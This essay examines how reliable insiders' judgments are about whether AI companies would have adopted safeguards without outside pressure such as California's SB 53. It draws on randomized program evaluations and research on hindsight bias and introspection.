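# Eliciting insiders' judgments of what their organization would have done anyway

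## Why insiders are asked, and what they can know

A counterfactual judgment is a person's view of what would have happened if some stated thing had been different. In AI governance, these judgments usually concern safeguards, which are specific measures to make an AI system or its developer safer, such as a published safety policy or a filter against misuse. Legislators, funders and researchers want to know whether a company adopted a safeguard because of outside pressure or would have adopted it anyway. Outside pressure includes laws, official requests, campaigns, lawsuits, press coverage and any other influence from beyond the company. Nobody can observe what the company would have done without that pressure, so these groups ask insiders, who are people with first-hand knowledge of the decision. Insiders may work in the company, in government or in an advocacy group that dealt with the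 company.

Companies also offer such judgments unprompted. In September 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, endorsed SB 53, a California bill on transparency in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). The bill would require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. The company wrote that these requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow" (Anthropic, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill later that month. Anthropic published its compliance plan on December 19 (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025) and wrote that the law ensures such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later."

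### Adoption and persistence

Anthropic's September and December sentences about SB 53 are compatible because Anthropic was answering a different question in each. The first was about adoption, whether developers would have taken up these practices without the law, and the second was about persistence, whether they would have kept them. Someone who reads only one of the sentences may conclude that the law changed nothing, from September's, or that it changed a lot, from December's. The September post also touched on persistence. A paragraph later, Anthropic warned that without the law, labs could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety programs in order to compete. An insider can sincerely say "yes, we would have done it anyway" and still believe that the law matters a great deal, but an interviewer who asks only about adoption will record that it made no difference.

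Both questions are about what lawyers call a but-for cause, something without which the outcome would not have happened. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the US Supreme Court's 2020 ruling on employment discrimination, Justice Neil Gorsuch described the test as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. An outcome can have several but-for causes. If a car crash would not have happened unless one driver ran a red light and another failed to signal a turn, both mistakes pass the test. A law can therefore be a but-for cause of a safeguard without being the main cause. The test also works poorly when two pressures were each enough alone, which is called overdetermination.

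It doesn't take an insider to establish that SB 53 was not a but-for cause of Anthropic's first published framework, because the framework came first. Anthropic has had its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document on how it tests for and limits extreme risks, since 2023. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. The bill's supporters don't dispute this order of events. A California State Senate press release from Wiener cites earlier voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, includes the legislature's finding that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice.

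The dates are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because "already follow" fits some of the bill's requirements, and some companies, better than others. Anthropic's examples were its Responsible Scaling Policy and its system cards, the long documents it releases with new models. It gave no example of already reporting incidents to California within 15 days, and the statute had to order the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel for those reports. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025. More than half of those announcements came in 2025, when Wiener's bill was already before the legislature, so the dates can't rule out the bill's influence on those companies.

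An insider's answer also depends on which pressure the question removes. A 2023 policy can't have been a response to a 2025 bill, but its drafters may well have been thinking of regulators, reporters, or worried customers. A truthful insider could therefore say that the organization would have adopted the policy without SB 53, but not without any outside pressure.

The bill's history also complicates insiders' answers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis, lists the changes lawmakers made to meet opponents' concerns: dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raising the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million. When lawmakers remove the requirements that companies resist, those left are mostly ones that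 companies find easy to meet, often because they already do. So when insiders say "We were doing this already", that is partly because of how the bill was written.

Persistence is harder to judge, since it concerns years that had not yet happened when Anthropic wrote. The claim depends heavily on the word "quietly". Under the statute, a large developer must comply with its published framework but may change that framework. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer can therefore drop a commitment legally if it does so openly and explains why. It also matters which document contains the commitment. In December Anthropic named a new Frontier Compliance Framework as its framework for SB 53 and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it later revised in 2026, would remain voluntary. A commitment that appears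 only in the voluntary policy seems to get little of the protection that the December sentence describes.

The worry behind that sentence is still reasonable. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study in which AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. This is a general reason to doubt that unenforced promises last, but it doesn't show what a particular company would have done by 2027 without the law.

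### Facts, reasons and counterfactual judgments

Suppose a policy manager at an AI company tells an interviewer that a draft of the safety policy existed in June, that the company published it because of an international summit, and that it would have published it even without the summit. The first claim states a fact, the second gives a reason, and the third is a counterfactual judgment. Claims tend to become less reliable in that order, mostly because there is less evidence that could correct the speaker.

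Actual events leave evidence. The draft has a file date, one person received it by email, and another remembers complaining about it. If the manager is wrong about June, a colleague or the server records can show it.

A reason existed, if it existed at all, in someone's head. Small and Cook (2021), in *Using Interviews to Understand Why*, examined how sociologists use interviews to recover the motives behind past actions, and they count five ways in which the stated motive can depart from the real one. People lie, and people misremember. The other three can affect an honest witness with a decent memory:

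- Reasonableness bias is the pull toward a motive that sounds sensible. Asked why they were late for work, people blame the trains and leave out that they felt like sleeping in.
- Intentionality bias is the habit of describing something unplanned as deliberate.
- Single-motive bias is stopping at the first sufficient answer. In one study that Small and Cook describe, parents in East and South Asia explained a preference for sons by the need for farm labor or support in old age. Only further questions brought out kinship rules and ancestor worship, which the researchers thought more central.

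Small and Cook also cite the sociologist Joseph Hopper, who interviewed divorcing people. Their accounts of what had happened in the marriage stayed fairly stable and messy, with failings on both sides and a lot of uncertainty. But when they described their motives, they gave a clear, one-sided purpose. A company's explanation of its safety policy could similarly leave out months of drift that are still visible in the meeting notes. Small and Cook add that many actions have no motive in their sense, because nobody weighed anything beforehand. People will probably still give a reason if an interviewer asks for one.

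A counterfactual judgment can't be checked against records such as emails, because the year without the summit didn't happen. Even an accurate account of the manager's reasons wouldn't show what the company would have done otherwise, because, as Small and Cook stress, a person's motives are not the same as the causes of the action. The manager may have published the policy because of the summit, even if the company would have published it by autumn anyway for a large customer. Conversely, a manager who never thought about a pending bill may have acted only because the legal department, which thought about it constantly, put the policy on the agenda.

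Some evaluators don't ask witnesses for causal claims, or at least don't treat the answers as evidence. Camacho Garland, Beach and Schmitt (2025), in *Working with interviews in Process Tracing evaluation methods*, give guidance for process tracing, a method that reconstructs, step by step, the actions linking a program to a result. They recommend asking people what they did, what they intended and how they perceived the other side's action. They warn that asking what connected the two actions invites speculation, sometimes about a connection that never existed. Early on, when the aim is to collect hypotheses to test, they do ask a program's managers open questions about how it could have worked.

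The order does not always hold. A manager can lie about the June draft, and a counterfactual judgment can be close to certain when the right fact supports it. If the company had signed a contract with an outside testing firm before anyone proposed the law, a reader needs little trust in the speaker to believe "we would have tested anyway." The value of such a judgment depends heavily on which facts the speaker can give to support it.

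### What insiders know and what they can't

The best argument for asking insiders is that they know facts outsiders don't. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as resting on the premise that frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk practices and then checks their claims. Insiders have at least as great an advantage in knowing how decisions were made. Outsiders first see a policy on the day it appears, while someone who worked on it knows whether it had a budget line before the summit, what deadline the team had and who set it, which objections came up, and which nearly won. In *Conducting Intensive Interviews and Elite Interviews*, the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild writes that the purpose of interviewing people chosen for their position is to get information about an event "that only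 that person can provide."

Insiders sometimes know things that the documents leave out. Camacho Garland and colleagues describe an evaluation of a program that helped migrants return to their home countries and find work there. The program's papers held little detail on how it was meant to strengthen local job agencies. Staff on site told the evaluators about the part that mattered, a scheme in which agency officers spent a few months working beside experienced advisers. Insiders can also correct a wrong guess about purpose. *Descriptive Accuracy in Interview-Based Case Studies* (Widner 2022), which draws on a decade of interviews with public officials for a Princeton program, describes research on why some mayors had invested in services for small children. The researchers supposed that the mayors wanted children ready for preschool, but the mayors who had made the most progress had larger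 aims. Some wanted less violence in the neighborhoods, and others wanted less inequality.

Being an insider is a matter of degree. Widner's interviewers ask how closely a person was involved, when they joined, and whether they saw the decision or heard about it from a colleague. She would usually give less weight to a latecomer whose account conflicts with the accounts of people closer to the events, but not always, because the latecomer may not have adopted the group's shared story and may have no reputation that depends on it.

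Being close to a decision helps an insider only up to a point, because "we would have done it anyway" is partly a prediction about other people. An insider has no first-hand knowledge of what colleagues would have done in meetings that never took place. Suppose a safeguard needed approval from the safety team, the finance department, the product group and the board, and an insider is 90 percent sure that each would have approved it without the law. If the four decisions are independent, the chance that all four would have approved is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. If the decisions depend on one another, the chance could be as low as 60 percent or as high as 90. People who feel sure of each approval will tend to feel sure of the overall outcome, even though it may be much less likely.

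Insiders know even less about rival companies, which may matter most to whether a safeguard would have lasted. Anthropic argued in September that competition would push labs to weaken their safety programs. If so, whether one company would have kept a safeguard depends on how fast the others cut theirs, and its own staff know little about that. They also can't know what later leaders would decide. An executive in 2025 can honestly say they intend to keep a policy, but the person with the power to drop it in 2028 may not have joined the company yet.

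### A decision with many authors

Even a decision that an organization did make may not reflect a single intention. Legal scholars have debated this for decades in the case of legislatures. In *Inside Congress's Mind*, Manning (2015) notes that otherwise opposed schools of thought share the premise that a complex body with many members has no subjective intention on the hard questions that reach the courts. The individual members have intentions, but there is no agreed way to combine them.

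Adding up insiders' testimony can give the wrong answer. Suppose a committee of five executives approves a safeguard by three votes to two, and one of the three voted yes only because of a new law. The safeguard would have failed without the law, so the law was a but-for cause. Yet the other four executives can truthfully tell an interviewer that the law made no difference to their vote. If the vote had instead been four to one, again with only one member moved by the law, that member could truthfully say, "I did it because of the law," even though the safeguard would still have passed three to two without it.

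Unlike a legislature, a company has a chain of command, and often one person who signs, so the interviewer has someone to ask about the final choice. But a chief executive chooses only among the options presented to them, and outside pressure may have had its effect much earlier, when a lawyer decided that the memo was worth writing. The chief executive can accurately say that nobody outside the company influenced the decision to sign. The interviewer would have to ask the lawyer whether there would have been anything to sign without that pressure.

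## How accurate these judgments are when an experiment can check them

An interviewer can't check the lawyer's answer to that question, but researchers can check answers to the same kind of question in a randomized experiment, where chance decides who gets help.

Suppose 1,000 unemployed people apply for a training course with 500 places, and the organizers draw the places by lot. A year later, 50 percent of the people who took the course have jobs, against 40 percent of those who lost the draw. Since only chance separated the groups, 40 percent is a good estimate of how many of the trained people would have had jobs without the course. A researcher can then ask the trained people how likely it is that they would have had a job without it. If their answers average 40 percent, they are right as a group. An average of 25 percent gives the course too much credit, and an average of 48 percent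 gives it too little. A company makes the second error when it wrongly says it would have adopted a safeguard anyway.

An experiment can check these judgments only on average. It can show that 500 people as a group guessed too high, but not which of them did, because each person either took the course or didn't, and the other outcome is never observed. Interviewers can therefore use experiments to judge how far to trust a kind of answer, but not to confirm any single answer.

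Few researchers have checked these judgments against an experiment. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, wrote that after more than a decade of looking they knew of three existing studies. The evidence comes from trainees, students and owners of small firms, so it applies to AI companies only by analogy.

### A business plan competition in Nigeria

In late 2011 Nigeria's president launched YouWiN!, a business plan competition that attracted almost 24,000 applications in its first year. Winners received about $50,000 on average. A lottery chose 729 of the 1,841 semi-finalists, which allowed McKenzie (2015) to measure the effect of the money. Winning raised the chance of having a firm with ten or more workers by over 20 percentage points.

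McKenzie (2016), in *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?*, then asked winners and losers about the outcome they did not get. Winners estimated the percent chance that they would be running a firm if they had lost, and the number of employees and monthly sales they would have had. Losers answered the same questions about winning.

The losers were roughly right about how much winning would have raised their chance of running a firm. McKenzie warns that this may have been easy, because the true effect was close to its upper limit. If nearly every winner runs a firm, a loser who guesses "almost certainly" will be right without knowing much about the program. The losers greatly overestimated how much winning would have increased the size of their firm, an effect that had no such limit.

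Despite their firsthand experience of the program, the winners overestimated how much winning had raised their chance of running a business and how much it had helped their firms grow, which means they were too pessimistic about how they would have done without it.

McKenzie found that the answers couldn't accurately rank which groups of participants benefited most. If everyone had made the error to the same degree, it would have done limited harm, because a funder could have marked all the answers down by, say, a third and still seen who had gained most. This is a problem for anyone who wants to interview insiders about several campaigns or bills and conclude that one mattered more than another. That comparison requires the errors to be similar across cases, and in Nigeria they apparently weren't.

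### Verdicts on job training

A much larger experiment covered the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), the main US federal training program for disadvantaged people from 1982 to 1998. *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2005) describes its design. Starting in late 1987, 20,601 applicants at 16 sites entered a lottery that usually gave them a two-in-three chance of a place. About 18 months later, interviewers asked those who had taken part a yes-or-no question: had the program "helped you get a job or perform better on the job"?

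Most people said yes, whether or not their group had gained anything. The figures come from a later presentation of the work by Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2012), *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*:

| Group | Share saying the program helped | Measured effect on earnings over 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Adult women | 65% | +$751 |
| Adult men | 63% | +$538 |
| Young women | 72% | −$45 |
| Young men | 67% | −$777 |

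Only the effect for adult women is clearly different from zero. The young people had no measurable average gain in earnings, yet they rated the program more highly than the adults did.

Four groups are too few to establish a relationship, so Smith and colleagues looked for one among individuals. An experiment measures the average effect but not each person's, so they tried two workarounds. In the first, they used background characteristics to predict how much each person had gained, then compared the predicted gains of people who said yes with those of people who said no. They ran 64 such comparisons, using different measures of work and earnings, different groups and two sets of characteristics. Five were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, about as many as chance alone would produce, and in three of those five the people who said yes had smaller predicted gains.

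The second method assumes that the program didn't change how people ranked by earnings, so someone in the middle with training would also have been in the middle without it. The estimated gain at each rank is then the earnings of trained people at that rank minus those of untrained people at the same rank. The correlation between verdicts and estimated gains was 0.77 among adult women, −0.45 among young men, −0.42 among young women, and close to zero among adult men.

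Both the women and the young men seem to have been reporting how well they were doing. In both groups, high earners tended to give more favorable verdicts than low earners. The high earners also had larger measured gains among the women, but not among the young men, so the women's verdicts could have matched their gains without good judgment.

Smith and colleagues' "lay scientist" view is that people find it hard to work out what would have happened otherwise, so they substitute something easier. Participants' verdicts on the program were predicted by their current success and, in many cases, by the change since before the program. Verdicts also varied with the kind of training, which suggests that some participants judged the program by its inputs, perhaps assuming that an expensive course must have helped more than job-search assistance. A company's staff could make the same mistake by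 judging a campaign's effect by the number of meetings it took.

A more charitable reading is that trainees were answering a different question. "Helped you" is vague, and a trainee may have had in mind a more pleasant job, or better prospects in five years. The answer could then be true but unrelated to earnings over 18 months. Smith and colleagues think this explains part of the result, especially in the JTPA data. But sincerity doesn't make an answer more useful to an interviewer who was asking about something else.

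Their 2021 book adds two programs. The National Supported Work Demonstration gave intensive help to school dropouts, long-term welfare recipients, former addicts and former convicts. Its survey asked participants whether the program had prepared them for a regular job, and their answers were again not consistently related to measured effects. In Connecticut Jobs First, a welfare reform that combined a time limit on benefits with generous rules on keeping earnings, participants' answers had a modest positive relationship with measured effects, particularly among older participants.

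The Jobs First survey asked people how far they agreed that, because of the time limit, "I went to work sooner than I would have." This statement names one feature of the program and one action that the person controlled, and it makes the comparison explicit. Smith and colleagues suspect that the wording explains the better result, but they can't be sure because the three programs differ in many other ways. If they are right, it would be better to ask a lab's policy staff "Did you publish the framework sooner because of the bill?" than "Did the bill help?"

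### "Before" in place of "without"

The before-and-after shortcut, though natural, gives the right answer only if nothing else would have changed. Someone whose earnings rose by $3,000 after a course may credit the course with the whole increase, although some of it would have come anyway with age or a better job market.

Memory can add to the error in these judgments. Smith and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Conway and Ross, who randomly assigned some students to an ineffective course on study methods. Afterwards, those students rated their study skills no higher than the other students rated theirs. They still reported an improvement, because they remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had said at the time.

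Lam and Valencia (2019), in *Retrospective Pretest and Counterfactual Self-Report*, tested whether people can tell "without the program" from "before the program." They asked 81 graduate students in education, who had spent an average of about two and a half years in their programs, to rate their current research skills on a scale from 1 to 7. A random half then rated their skills just before they enrolled, and the other half rated the skills they would have had if they had never enrolled. The "before" ratings averaged 3.17, and the "without" ratings averaged 3.10.

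Lam and Valencia suggest that the students couldn't imagine what their skills would have been without graduate school, so they reported the skills they had started with. That may be right, but a teacher who never went to graduate school might not have learned to run a focus group or a statistical analysis in those years, in which case the two skill levels really would be about the same. The sample is also small. The gain in skills was 1.20 points by one method and 0.95 by the other, and the margin of error on the difference would allow a gap of about 0.6, half the larger gain. The experiment gives good reason to suspect that the students used their starting skills as a shortcut, but it doesn't prove it.

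The same problem affects the more encouraging results. Lam and Valencia describe a 2014 study in which Mueller, Gaus and Rech had people spend about ten minutes on a website about climate-friendly shopping, then asked what they would intend to do if they had never seen it. Mueller and Gaus followed this in 2015 with a randomized experiment on a 30-minute television documentary about the organic food industry. In both studies, effects calculated from participants' counterfactual answers were moderately close to effects calculated from a comparison group. The match was better for attitudes and intentions than for reported behavior. Mueller and Gaus wrote that the method was not yet ready for use in evaluations.

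Lam and Valencia object that almost nothing else can change in a person's life in ten or thirty minutes. A person's state before the documentary is practically the same as it would have been without the documentary, so anyone who reports the first will seem to have imagined the second correctly. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence of how accurately someone can imagine two years without a law.

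In AI governance, a manager may judge what a company would have done without a law by recalling what it did before the law. This can overstate or understate the law's effect. Suppose a company published its first safety framework in late 2025, and a manager says it would not have done so without SB 53 because it had none in 2024. That gives SB 53 too much credit if the company would have followed its competitors anyway. A manager whose company already had a framework before SB 53 will say that it would still have one without the law. That answer can give SB 53 too little credit, because the manager has not considered that the practice might have weakened since.

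### Asking about a hundred similar people

Smith and colleagues proposed two replacements for the usual questions. The simpler one asks for the percent chance that the respondent would be employed today if they had not taken part. This makes the comparison explicit, and researchers can compare the average answer directly with the participants' actual employment rate. The other asks the respondent to imagine 100 people like them who were accepted into the same program but never received the service because someone unexpectedly canceled it, and to estimate how many of them are employed today. This question defines being employed as working at least 35 hours in each of the last four weeks.

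Brudevold-Newman, Honorati and colleagues (2023), in *A Firm of One's Own*, tried both approaches in Nairobi, with 905 women aged 17 to 20 from three poor neighborhoods. A lottery offered 40 percent of them a program to open a salon or food cart, with training, equipment and visits from a mentor. It offered another 20 percent about $239 in cash with no conditions, and the remaining 40 percent formed the comparison group. In the second year, the researchers asked each woman in the first two groups to think of 100 similar applicants the program had turned away and say how many were now running a business. They then asked the same about 100 applicants the program had admitted, and took the difference as her belief about the program's effect.

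The women's beliefs about their programs' effects were close to the measured effects. Women in the training group thought their program had raised the share running a business by 12.3 percentage points, and the measured effect was 11.2. Women in the cash group thought 10.6, and the measured effect was 12.3. They also correctly believed that both programs had slightly reduced wage employment.

Asking the women in the training group about both admitted and rejected applicants helped. They underestimated how many people in both groups had paid jobs, so most of the error canceled out when the researchers subtracted one guess from the other. The error would have remained if the researchers had compared the women's guess about rejected applicants with the true figure for admitted ones.

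The women's answers about themselves were much worse:

| Share running a business in the second year | Training group | Cash group |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share in this group | 36.1% | 37.1% |
| Actual share in the comparison group | 24.3% | 24.3% |
| Women's guess for 100 similar applicants turned away | 25.9% | 27.2% |
| Women's guess for themselves without the program | 39.9% | 30.9% |

Taken at face value, the training group's answers about themselves imply that the program reduced business ownership by 3.8 points (36.1 minus 39.9). But ownership was 11.8 points higher in the training group than in the comparison group. The table breaks down the 15.6-point gap between these two estimates. The women overestimated ownership among similar applicants by 1.6 points, and they rated their own chances 14 points higher than those of similar applicants. Any one woman may have been right to rate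 herself higher, but the women's chances can't on average have been 14 points better than those of women like them.

In the same survey, the women were nearly right about the program's effect on people like them but badly wrong about its effect on themselves. This may be the most useful finding in the literature for someone planning to interview insiders.

Brudevold-Newman and colleagues attribute the inflated answers to hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been likely all along, and to people's habit of crediting themselves for their successes. They also offer hindsight bias as an explanation of McKenzie's results, but someone who thinks their success was bound to happen would give a prize too little credit, and McKenzie's winners gave it too much. The before-and-after shortcut might explain the winners' answers, if they were thinking back to a time when they had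 a smaller firm or none. It can't explain the answers of the women in Nairobi. Only 15 percent of them were earning any income when they applied, so a woman who answered from memory of that time would have put her chances far below 39.9 percent.

Both Nairobi programs moved about one woman in ten into running a business, but the cash group overestimated their own chances, relative to those of similar women, by only 3.7 points, compared with 14 in the training group. The researchers think the difference arose because training and mentoring changed how women saw themselves. After a year or more as a salon owner with a mentor, a woman may find it hard to imagine that she could have been anything else.

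### From trainees to companies

None of these respondents had much to hide. A salon owner in Nairobi loses nothing by telling a researcher that the program made her business possible. The errors in the experiments are therefore those of people who are trying to answer honestly. Self-interest can add further errors when a company wants the public to think that it acted on principle, or wants to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary.

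Honest errors run in both directions, so an interviewer can't correct for them by always adjusting the same way. McKenzie's winners and many of the JTPA trainees over-credited the help they got. If companies erred only in that direction, "we would have done it anyway" would, if anything, be too modest a claim. But the Nairobi training group, who received a new occupation and a new idea of who they were as well as money, heavily under-credited their help. A safeguard that began as a response to outside pressure can similarly become part of how a company sees itself, with a team, a budget and new employees who joined because of it. Staff may therefore give the least credit to the pressures that changed their company most deeply, though nobody has tested this on companies.

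Advocates may instead overestimate their effect. Lam and Valencia mention a 1997 study of drug education and prevention programs for high school students, in which staff systematically overestimated the programs' effect on the students. Campaigners who worked on a bill for a year are in a similar position, and probably believe in their work just as sincerely.

The method that worked best in Nairobi is also hard to copy. Women there could look around the neighborhood and see who had opened a salon. A lab's policy manager can't picture 100 similar companies, because there are perhaps a dozen, and knows little about what goes on inside them. The researchers also averaged hundreds of answers, so mistakes in opposite directions canceled out. A study of one company's decision may have five witnesses who have all talked to one another. An interviewer can still ask "What would a developer like yours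 have done without the law?" before "What would you have done?" The first question might bring out a less flattering estimate, and if the two answers differ widely, the interviewer has reason to ask what makes this company different.

McKenzie's study comes closest to a test on organizations, because it asked owners to predict their firms' headcount. But most of these firms were small, and one person made the decisions. Grant programs could provide a better test. An evaluator could ask funded organizations what they would have done with their projects if the funder had turned them down, and compare their answers with what rejected applicants with nearly the same scores did. If 60 percent of the funded organizations said they would have gone ahead anyway, and 30 percent of those rejected applicants did go ahead, the gap would be a first estimate of how much organizations underestimate the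 effect of outside help.

With enough cases like that, even biased answers could become useful. *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations* (Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues, 2021) develops methods for estimating causal effects by combining people's real choices with their hypothetical evaluations. These methods need data on real choices, and little exists so far for AI safeguards. SB 53 may provide some, because lawmakers raised its revenue threshold and so exempted developers between the old and new figures from having to publish a framework. What those developers publish over the next few years will be a check on what large developers say they would have done without the law. The check will be very rough, because smaller companies have smaller safety teams and their customers may expect frameworks anyway.

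## How memory and hindsight change the answer

The researchers in Nairobi suspected that hindsight bias had inflated the women's guesses about themselves. Hindsight bias is one of several errors people make while honestly trying to recall a decision. Most of these errors make people more likely to say "we would have done it anyway," but a few make them more likely to repeat whatever story they already tell.

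### Hindsight

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the first direct tests of hindsight bias, later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some then estimated the chances of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Others made the same estimates after reading one more sentence that said how the war had ended. Fischhoff varied the ending, so most of these students read a false one.

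Students who had read an ending rated it more probable than students who had read none in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one group, students who had read no ending gave the British a 34 percent chance of winning, and those who had read that the British won gave them 57 percent. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. According to the passage, British officers had learned caution only after severe setbacks. In another group, students who read of a British victory rated this fact's importance at 5.8 out of 7, and those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.1. An insider who knows that the company published its safety policy may similarly remember the supportive memo as decisive and the finance department's objection as a formality.

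Fischhoff then asked new students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. They still rated its likelihood 9.2 points too high. Students who tried to guess the answers of other, uninformed students were 8.7 points too high. Neither figure was reliably better than the original 10.8, so asking an insider to "forget for a moment that the policy passed" is unlikely to help much. Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct their earlier perspective might.

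Another of his studies, with Ruth Beyth, is closer to an interview with an insider. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants estimated the chances of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to remember their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. It is therefore also unsafe to ask an insider "How likely did you think it was in June?" if the answer will come only from memory.

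Hindsight bias is modest in size. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average shift of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, about 65 percent of people who know an outcome will rate it as more likely than the average person who doesn't know it. The effect was smaller for real events than for general-knowledge questions. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), reported a correlation of 0.17 and called the effect small. That correlation corresponds to a shift of about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two reviews found effects of similar size.

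Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's own experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an index of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and a shift of 0.60, and two failures. For one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although pooling all their comparisons gave a shift of 0.12. The other failure may not be independent of this one, because the two summaries describe the result in almost the same words. The wider literature is large enough that the bias is very probably real, but an interviewer can't assume that every witness has it.

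In Fischhoff's first experiment, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it. An insider who would have given the policy a 50 percent chance in June might remember it as 67 percent, and one who would have said 20 percent might remember 33. Only about 2 percent of the students who knew an ending called it certain. So if an insider says the policy was always going to happen, hindsight is probably not the whole explanation. The insider may have good evidence, or may be making another error as well.

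Hindsight can also bias the answer in either direction. Fischhoff's students judged how likely an outcome was given everything that came before it. They didn't remove one of the causes and judge again. If an insider remembers adoption as nearly certain before the bill appeared, the bill will seem to have changed nothing. But if the bill was already public, the insider may remember the whole sequence as inevitable, including the bill ("Of course we published, the state was about to make us"), and so give the law too much credit. The interviewer needs to know when the outcome began to look certain and what had already happened by then.

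### Opinions people forget they changed

An insider may also forget that they ever opposed the safeguard. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which Goethals and Reckman surveyed high school students on 30 social issues. One was busing, the practice of sending children to schools in other neighborhoods to integrate them racially. A week or two later, the researchers put the students into groups of three who agreed about busing, and added a fourth student secretly prepared to argue the other side. After the discussion, opponents of busing were much less opposed, and most supporters had turned against it.

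The researchers then asked the students to recall their original answers, warning that the questionnaires had been kept and would be checked. Students in a comparison group remembered their answers accurately, but the persuaded students didn't. The former supporters remembered having been against busing, and on average remembered being more strongly against it than the former opponents did. None of the persuaded students reported that the discussion had changed their position. Most said it had broadened their awareness of the issue or supported what they already thought.

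Insiders who have changed their minds may not remember doing so, which is a worry for anyone who interviews them. Suppose a product manager thought in 2023 that outside testing of AI models was a waste of time, but came to support it after a year of hearing from academics and officials. The manager may now sincerely remember having always been in favor. When an interviewer asks what the company would have done without those conversations, the manager starts from an opinion that the conversations produced, and answers that the company would have tested anyway.

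The error probably depends on the kind of pressure. A manager can obey a rule to avoid a fine without changing their mind, and still remember disliking it. But a manager who was persuaded came to agree, and may forget ever having needed persuading. Insiders may therefore give more credit to threats than to arguments, even where the arguments had more effect. The busing experiment lasted only weeks and used teenagers, so applying this to companies is conjecture, but an interviewer can easily check it by looking for what the manager wrote in 2023.

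### Reasons that sound right

People who remember their old opinions correctly may still be wrong about why they acted. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behavior by choosing the most plausible of the usual causes of such behavior, rather than by examining what went on in their minds. The explanation they choose may happen to be right.

In their best-known example, they asked 52 passersby in a shop to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered, "usually with a worried glance at the interviewer."

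A second experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, compared people's explanations with outsiders' guesses. Women read a long file on a job applicant and then rated her on several qualities. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee during the interview, to measure how much each affected the ratings. They then asked the women how much each detail had affected their ratings, and asked people who hadn't read the file to guess.

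For ratings of intelligence, the women's explanations matched the measured effects almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94, and the outsiders did just as well, at 0.98. Both groups were right because everyone knows that good grades make a person seem intelligent. For ratings of how likable the applicant was, the women's explanations had a correlation of −0.31 with the measured effects, and the outsiders again did about as well. Common sense was a poor guide to likability, and having made the ratings themselves didn't help the women explain them.

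If insiders were like this, a reporter could write down a company's reasons for its safety policy without calling anyone there. But the evidence has serious critics. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that the shoppers may have explained themselves correctly. People tend to look at the row from left to right, comparing each item with the one before. A shopper who prefers the newer pair whenever it seems no worse will therefore choose the last of four identical pairs. On this account, the shopper really was judging quality, and position mattered only because it set the order. Newell and Shanks compare this with someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. It would be strange to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice. They also cite later studies in which people predicted their own responses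 better than observers could. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, similarly objects that skeptics have confused the process of deciding with its causes.

Introspection also looks more accurate in newer experiments. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two rental homes, or two movies, that differed in nine respects, and then report how much weight they had given to each respect. The average correlation between the reported weights and the actual weights, which the researchers worked out from the choices, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for movies. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices and could earn money for guessing well.

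The participants had good conditions for self-knowledge because they reported right after making 100 similar choices, with the relevant features listed in front of them. An insider recalls one decision, perhaps a year later, without a list of what influenced it. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped with time, as people forget what was present and replace it with something plausible.

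Newell and Shanks's objection also gives little reason to trust counterfactual judgments. The shoppers may have been right that they chose on quality, but if someone had moved the favored pair to the far left, many would have taken a different one. Position was a but-for cause of their choices even though no shopper chose a pair for its position. An executive may likewise know why a proposal was attractive but not how it reached the agenda.

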